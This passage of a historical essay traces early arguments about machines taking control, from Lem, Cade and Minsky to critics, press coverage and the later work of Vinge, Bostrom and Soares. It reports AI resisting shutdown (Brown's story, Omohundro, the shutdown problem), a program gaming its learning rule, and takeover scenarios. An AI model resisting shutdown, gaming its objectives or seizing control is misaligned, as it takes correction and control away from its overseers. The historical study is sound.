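Lem considered a law against any coordinating machine whose results its human controller could not assess. He dismissed it as "pure fiction", because a growing economy would need more coordination than people could supply. He also thought the machines would become harder to switch off, because each improvement makes people more dependent on technology. A modern city becomes a nightmare when the electricity fails, while a medieval one needed only food and water. A man with a device that keeps his heart beating is alive thanks to civilisation, but depends on it for batteries.

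In his last and mildest version, the machine gives no orders, and people may overrule it whenever they like. But each time they do, they find that its advice would have worked better, and "after several painful lessons" they behave like an obedient child. Turing's joke about intellectuals trying to understand the machines depends on people deferring to the machines, and this passage at least gives a reason why they would.

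This is a good reason to defer on decisions that people make often, but a weaker one on decisions that a country makes only once. A farmer who ignores the machine's planting date and loses part of his crop, while his neighbours follow it and do well, will probably follow it next year. If a government rejects the machine's plan for heavy industry and things go badly, nobody can see what the rejected plan would have done. People might still defer because the machine had been right about the crops, but that record would not show whether it was right about heavy industry.

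Lem conceded that all this might be for people's own good. If the advice is better, they get almost everything they wanted except control. The danger comes from combining this example with the one about tooth decay. Twenty years of good advice on crops and trains would give people good reason to stop checking, and the committee that approved the medicine would probably not have needed its veto for a long time.

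### Mechanical ministers

Lem wrote about one society or the whole planet, so he had little to say about a country that prefers to make its own decisions but has a powerful neighbour that leaves them to machines.

In *Intelligence in the universe*, MacGowan and Ordway (1966) defended the premise that a machine can think. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in his Playboy essay *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), quoted their claim that a general-purpose computer "can think in every sense of the word", provided that thinking is explicitly defined. Clarke called the proviso "the joker", since there are almost as many definitions of thinking as there are thinkers.

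The claim is also not quite true. Somebody might explicitly define thinking as the ability to tell, for any program, whether it will ever stop running, and no computer can do that. MacGowan and Ordway could safely have claimed that if a definition describes steps a machine can follow, a general-purpose computer with enough storage can follow them. But whether machines can think does not determine whether they would govern people. Lem's regulator only finds correlations, and a government could become as dependent on it as on a machine that thinks.

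In a 1966 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes at length, Cade argued that a machine with superhuman thinking ability would take a major national effort to build, so a nation that built one would use it to the full, including for major policy decisions. The machine could not make effective decisions if the nation restricted its information, but giving it everything would "virtually" surrender control to its judgment. Cade still thought somebody was certain to build one, perhaps in a country more used to dictatorship, because a nation led by a superior and unemotional intelligence would soon dominate the world. Other nations would then have to submit to "mechanical ministers" of their own or to a nation that already had them. He expected this to end in a single authority over the whole Earth.

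Good had also imagined a single machine for the whole world, but his arises when the American and Russian machines agree to join. In Cade's version, governments alone bring it about, each for a sensible reason. Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, published the same year, has a more dramatic plot, in which a superpower's computer improves itself until it can take control of the planet.

The first half of Cade's dilemma is sound, since a machine that plans the economy without knowing what the army spends will plan it badly. The second half does not follow, because a machine can have full information without having the authority to decide. A finance minister's officials may know far more than he does about taxes, yet he can still refuse to sign. Cade needs something like Lem's argument, that the minister will be unable to judge what he is signing, to show that full information leads to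 surrender. The dilemma also treats information as all or nothing, but a government could give a machine all its data on harvests and railways while withholding its data on the police.

Cade's claim about world domination is weaker still. Better decisions do not create steel or soldiers, so a small country would remain small however well it was governed. By 1966 a state with nuclear weapons could also deter a rival that was much better run.

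### Whether a state can hold back

But suppose Cade was right about the advantage. Two equally strong states must each decide whether to obey their machine's advice immediately or take the time to check it first. The figures are invented and show how well one state does, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival checks | Rival obeys |
|---|---|---|
| State checks | 3 | 1 |
| State obeys | 4 | 2 |

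The state does better by obeying whether the rival checks (4 instead of 3) or obeys (2 instead of 1). The rival reasons the same way, so both obey and get 2, although both would have got 3 by checking. The governments can reach this result without being foolish or being persuaded by their machines.

The result depends on the figure of 4, which assumes that unchecked advice is good. If an unchecked machine makes mistakes so serious that a state obeying alone gets only 2, a state does better to keep checking unless its rival is already obeying. Two states that both check could then keep checking indefinitely, provided each could tell what the other was doing. Cade treated surrender as inevitable because he gave the machine a superior intelligence and did not consider that it might be wrong. The pressure to obey would be greatest where speed matters most, as with the machines Wiener expected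 to help decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

The most obvious reply to both Lem and Cade is that institutions can limit what they delegate. Beer's board of owners was one version of this reply. Lem gave another when he wrote that decisions should remain in human hands, though he later lost confidence in it. Beer's board has more merit than Lem allowed. Lem offered a choice between a machine that refers every decision to people and one that refers none, but organisations routinely use something in between. A bank lets a branch manager approve small loans and sends large ones to head office. A mill could let its machine order coal and set shifts, but require the board's agreement before the machine dismissed more than ten people in a month.

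Such a limit puts the mill at a disadvantage, because a competitor without one can act faster. Within a country, the law can remove this disadvantage by imposing the same limit on every mill, as it already does with working hours. Lem conceded that such a law would reduce the harm to workers. His claim that the economy would force people to abandon any limit assumes that they would always choose the extra wealth, and some do not. Playboy's essay mentions the Amish of Pennsylvania, who reject much modern technology and prosper. But the Amish can do without an army because the country around them is not trying to conquer them.

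Cade's argument is harder to answer than Lem's because states have no parliament above them to impose the same limit on everyone. They can sign a treaty setting such a limit, but it would be difficult to enforce. An inspector can count missiles, but he cannot easily tell whether a minister who has approved his machine's last five hundred recommendations examined and agreed with each one or signed them without reading.

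## Minsky, the critics and the press: how the claim was received

Most of the people who warned about machines in these years did not work in artificial intelligence, the field that grew out of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. But Marvin Minsky of M.I.T., one of the field's leaders, wrote in *Scientific American* in September 1966 that machines able to improve themselves would surpass people, and he left open whether people could keep control of them.

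### What a program would need

Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the central passage. Minsky wrote that a program can improve itself substantially only if it has at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement.

Suppose a chess program spends 90 per cent of its time listing moves and 10 per cent scoring positions. Doubling the speed of listing moves saves 45 per cent of its time, while doubling the speed of scoring saves only 5 per cent. A program with a model of its own workings can tell which part to speed up first, while one without a model has to try changes at random. A program can confirm that it has become faster by checking a clock. A change in how it scores positions is harder to judge, because the program may win its next game with the new rule and lose the ten after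 that.

Minsky saw no inherent reason why a machine could not meet both requirements. But he thought the programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough", because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. For example, a program of 10,000 instructions might improve one of 1,000, which might improve one of 100, but none of them could improve itself. Von Neumann had described the same tendency in ordinary machine tools, which make things simpler than themselves. Like him, Minsky expected an abrupt change once a machine could handle something as complicated as itself, and wrote that "a rapid evolutionary process" would then begin.

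The process might also stop very soon. Suppose a program can understand programs up to its own length of 10,000 instructions, and its first improvement adds 1,000 more. Unless the improvement also enables it to understand a program of 11,000 instructions, it can't improve itself again. A machine's understanding has to grow at least as fast as its complexity, and Minsky's two requirements don't ensure that it will.

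In a passage of the article that Arthur C. Clarke quoted in Playboy, Minsky called it unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". He gave only half a sentence to the question of control, to which Wiener had devoted a whole lecture. Minsky wondered whether people could retain "some sort of control", "assuming that we would want to", and then said that the presence of superior beings would change human life utterly.

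### Why he proposed no work on control

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, had divided the field's problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. The list did not include control of the machines, which proves little, because a survey of ways to make machines solve problems need not cover ways to stop them. But by 1966 Minsky had raised the doubt himself, and he still did not turn it into a research problem.

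Minsky and his colleagues still had to defend the idea that a machine could think at all, so they had little reason to study machines that might become too intelligent. *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, a history of the field, describes a time when people considered artificial intelligence itself "a strange and impossible effort". Wiener's warning also came from cybernetics, a rival field whose rejection is one of the foundations of the historian Pamela McCorduck's account of early artificial intelligence.

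Minsky may also have thought that work on controlling intelligent machines could wait. Darrach reported in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a 1970 *Life* magazine article, that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert wanted the problem of control solved before anyone put computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival. That order is sensible, but someone still has to solve the problem. Minsky told Darrach that he had warned the Pentagon, which paid for most of the research, "again and again" that it was getting into dangerous country, and that officials did not seem to understand.

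Researchers could have started on a small scale, without a machine anywhere near human intelligence. Samuel had found that his checkers program could satisfy its learning rule perfectly without learning anything about checkers, and he had prevented this by holding one part of the score constant. Researchers could have collected similar cases from other programs and worked out what they had in common.

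### Critics who denied the premise

The simplest reply to Minsky was that no machine came close to the abilities that worried him. Mortimer Taube, a pioneer of library indexing, argued in *Computers and Common Sense* (1961) that thinking machines were a myth. He complained that researchers described what machines might do one day as though it had already been achieved. He also held that computers handle formal symbols, whereas the meaning of ordinary language is not formal.

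The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more detailed case in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He argued that work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case succeeded early on easy cases and then achieved very little. In his view, people succeed at harder cases because they can tell what matters without first checking everything. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks weak and only then counts out moves, whereas a program has to count them out from the start.

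The researchers' own forecasts helped their critics. According to Burck, Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, and still stood by the prediction in 1964. In 1958 he and Newell wrote that the world already had machines "that think, that learn and that create". The New York Review of Books quoted that sentence 25 years later as an example of the field's boasting.

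Taube and Dreyfus had a strong case against the forecasts but a weaker one against Minsky's argument, which did not depend on a date. If one method stalls, another may still succeed. Burden and his co-authors describe how large neural networks later beat a world champion at Go and language models began writing computer code from a description of what it should do. The critics' doubts also do little to weaken Wiener's argument, because a machine doesn't need much intellect to carry out a bad order too quickly for anyone to stop it.

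Some of the sceptical evidence was also poor. Burck passed on an estimate that duplicating the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But he also wrote that the brain has about 10 billion cells with 100 connections each, which would cost only $10.5 billion at those prices. The larger figure is right only if every cell is connected to every other.

Paul Armer of RAND answered the usual objections in "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines", published in *Computers and Thought* in 1963. He thought it unfair, for example, to compare machines with people at their best. He did not expect to convert the objectors and asked them only to tolerate the research. He suggested thinking of intelligence as a continuum, with existing machines near the bottom, which makes "Can machines think?" a question of degree.

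Dreyfus replied to people who measured progress on such a scale that, by their standard, the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. He was right that a method can make some progress towards a goal and never reach it. But to show that this was true of computers, he needed to identify what they could never do, and a list of stalled programs suggests such a limit without proving it.

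Defenders of the machines often explained the hostility psychologically. Turing had blamed the pride of intellectuals. Clarke wrote that some people would deny the existence of artificial intelligence "even if they encountered it", and predicted that once a computer was chess champion they would say that chess does not involve real thinking. These explanations may well fit some of the critics, but an objection can be correct even if the person making it has a bad motive. Enthusiasts had motives too, since many needed money for their research.

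### Machines too shallow to trust

The psychologist Ulric Neisser agreed that machines were nothing like human minds, and this difference worried him. Burck reports at length his argument that human thought develops as a person grows, is bound up with feelings, and serves many motives at once, whereas a program works only on the problem somebody has given it. If machines thought as people do, Neisser said, there would be "no more reason to fear them than to fear men". He feared that people would leave social, military and moral decisions to machines that lacked the necessary motives.

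David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, also worried that computers' neat and decisive answers would tempt people to stop making value judgments and to escape responsibility. Their example was a computer that plots a new highway's route from physical factors and ignores how ugly the result will be. Like Wiener, they warned that military systems might react before the people nominally in charge had time to decide.

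Burck replied that competition would keep businesses careful, because a company that handed over its judgment to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter rivals. This argument holds where the company suffers for its own mistakes. But when a highway route is badly chosen, the people living beside the ugly road suffer, and no competitor can offer them a better route.

### What the public read

Berkeley had discussed how society might control thinking machines in the last chapter of *Giant Brains* (1949). He was mainly concerned with unemployment and automatic weapons, both of which depend on what people use machines for.

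*The New York Times* nearly published a version of Wiener's argument the same year. Freethink recounts that its editor asked him for an essay on the coming machine age, rejected two drafts, then asked for the first one again to combine them. Wiener declined. The second draft, which survives, already included the Monkey's Paw and warned that machines would do what people asked and "not what we ought to ask them to do". Wiener thought automatic weapons might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival.

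The headlines Wiener did get were cruder. One read "Machines That Think Held Evil", though he usually blamed the people who gave the orders. In 1960 another newspaper reported that IBM experts said electronic brains were no threat to take over man's world. This answered Wiener's warning that the machine dominance Butler foresaw would come nearer as machines became more capable. Someone who read only the headlines would have learned that experts disagreed about whether machines were wicked or would take over, but nothing about speed or badly chosen aims.

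In *Fortune*, Burck did better, distinguishing three fears: that computers would cause intolerable unemployment, that they would become so intelligent that they would humiliate people, and that people would let them make important decisions. He thought the third would not matter if the second came true, because a machine with more brainpower than people would also have better judgment. This does not follow, because a machine might be far better than people at finding ways to reach an aim even if the aim were wrong, as in Wiener's war game.

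Clarke thought the stupidity of existing computers had given the public a false sense of security. Newspapers liked to print stories about computers that sent out bills for $1,000,000,004.95 or threatened legal action over debts of $0.00. Clarke compared people who found these stories comforting to a buggy-whip manufacturer in 1900 who cheered up whenever he saw a broken-down car. He also said the fault was almost always a programmer's oversight. A computer that demands payment of $0.00 is probably following a rule about unpaid accounts exactly as somebody wrote it, so the stories that reassured people were also harmless examples of what Wiener feared.

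### The robot in *Life*

On its contents page for 20 November 1970, Life advertised "the fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own". The machine was Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Darrach watched it look for a block on a platform, push a ramp into place, roll up the ramp and knock the block off. SRI's own account, *Shakey the Robot*, calls it the first mobile robot that could perceive and reason about its surroundings, and says it could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects.

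Darrach called Shakey the first electronic person. He wrote that, with the right equipment and some basic instructions, the robot could explore the moon for months without direction from Earth, though it understood only about 100 words of written English. He mistakenly gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. He also wrote that a checkers program could beat all but a few of the world's best players, although Samuel's program had repeatedly lost to Hellman some years earlier.

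The best-known part of the article is a forecast by Minsky. Darrach quotes him as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. It would educate itself to genius level within a few months, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". Other researchers told Darrach that this was somewhat optimistic, and many said they would need fifteen years.

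Minsky later disputed the quotations. His earlier forecasts give some reason to believe him about the dates. Burck reported in 1964 that Minsky expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways in thirty years, and American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying in 1967 that the problem would be substantially solved "within a generation". If he said what *Life* printed, he had shortened his forecast drastically in three years. But he may have said it without meaning it. Horgan, in *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, recalls that a former associate begged him not to take advantage of Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances", and advised him to ask whether Minsky meant what he said.

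The article's most famous line has the same problem. According to Darrach, Minsky said that if people were lucky, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". American Heritage quotes him as saying that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". These may be two versions of a joke he enjoyed telling, and neither is good evidence of a considered forecast.

Minsky's remarks about control are easier to accept, because they agree with what he published in 1966. Asked why people could not just unplug a dangerous machine, he compared switching off a system that ran a country's economy or defences to cutting off the country's food supply. He added that the Russians were only about three years behind, and would have the United States at their mercy if it switched its system off. Minsky's operators could still use the switch, unlike Good's, whom the machine had replaced, but using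 it would do their country too much harm. A country could reduce that harm by keeping a simpler system in reserve, though it would have to maintain that system and practise using it.

Darrach also described a safeguard: programmers could make a computer test each important decision for its value to human beings. But a machine that wrote its own programs could presumably write one that overrode the test, even without malice. This shows only that the test could fail, because the machine would still need a reason to override it. Samuel's derived intentions would provide a reason if the test kept blocking plans that served the machine's task.

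### People who welcomed successors

Some people who expected machines to surpass humans did not think this would be a disaster. When Darrach asked whether circuits were replacing the human brain, Minsky answered "And why not?" and called the brain a computer "made out of meat". *Human Enhancement Beyond the Machine Age*, an article for designers, quoted Minsky's sentence about rapid evolution to create some urgency about using the new technology in toys, furniture, homes and cities.

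Clarke was the most cheerful. He imagined a world of perhaps a million people, many of them nomads, with most of the land returned to wilderness. The machines would go their own way under the sea or in space, sharing knowledge that people might not understand, and there would be "no areas of conflict". He suggested that humanity's role might be not to worship God but to create him. He also retold a Fredric Brown story in which someone asks a supercomputer whether there is a God. The computer makes sure that people can no longer cut off its power, then answers, "Now there is."

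Clarke gave no reason why the machines would leave people the land. He joked that if they considered a larger population an epidemic, they might order euthanasia for anyone with an IQ below 150. If they could give such an order, the peace in his future would depend entirely on what they wanted. But he also pointed out that very few studies of computers' effects on society, if any, had faced the problem of control, and he found Minsky's "assuming that we would want to" especially ominous.

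Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, told Darrach that he hoped people and machines would work together without conflict. If they could not, he said, "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise." He and Wiener could have agreed about what machines would do and still disagreed about whether to prevent it. Quillian's choice also assumes that intelligence alone deserves loyalty, which he did not defend, at least in the interview. Good had seen no value in an intelligent society without consciousness.

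### The revival

Burden and his co-authors write that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, drew heavily on Good's argument in a 1993 essay on what Vinge called the singularity. They add that he considered the possibility of human extinction if people could neither prevent nor confine it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was more hopeful about the singularity and predicted it for 2045. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute that aimed to build safe advanced AI and later turned to studying its dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought many of the arguments together in his book *Superintelligence*. The astronomer Martin Rees was sceptical, and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

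Burden and his co-authors credit the speculative arguments of the twentieth century with "a profound influence on later thinkers". The claim is well supported for Good, because Vinge openly built on his work. For some of the others, there is more evidence of resemblance than of influence. Stephen Omohundro, for example, argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, because a system that no longer exists cannot achieve its goal. His argument follows easily from Samuel's account of derived intentions, but Samuel is an unlikely source because he was trying to show that people had nothing to fear.

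Turing, Good and Minsky all discussed switching machines off, but they did not ask how much a machine should value being switched off. Nate Soares and his colleagues later did, and found a problem with every answer. A machine that values shutdown too little will resist it, and one that values it too much will try to make people press the shutdown button. A machine that is indifferent to shutdown has reason to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

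Once the subject had become respectable, commentators traced it to more early writers. *Scientific American* reprinted Minsky's paragraph after fifty years and called it a veiled warning, though he had stated his doubt about control openly. In 2019 the editor John Brockman published 25 essays prompted by Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* carried an Ars Technica story that presented Butler's 1863 letter as a prediction of AI takeover, though Butler had no idea of a computer and was at least half joking.

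People also use the same texts to argue that there is nothing to worry about. Freethink's article, part of a project that collects past panics about technology, treats Wiener as an early alarmist whose prophecies did not come true. Like Samuel's verdict of 1981, it takes the years without a disaster as evidence against the warning, although Wiener's warning depended on how people used the machines.

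Historians have reason to object to both uses. Gonçalves argued in 2024 that people who read Turing's imitation game as a practical test miss its place in the disputes of 1949, and Turing's line about machines taking control needs the same care. Later accounts have changed von Neumann's "singularity" even more. Burden and his co-authors write that he used the word for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly rapid, which is more definite than anything in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, the only source for the remark.

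Collecting passages that resemble later worries can also make a few asides look like a movement. Turing and Good, for instance, mostly mentioned the danger in passing. But Clarke had already grouped some of these writers together in 1968, when he quoted Minsky, Good, and MacGowan and Ordway in one essay and complained that hardly anyone was studying the problem they had raised.
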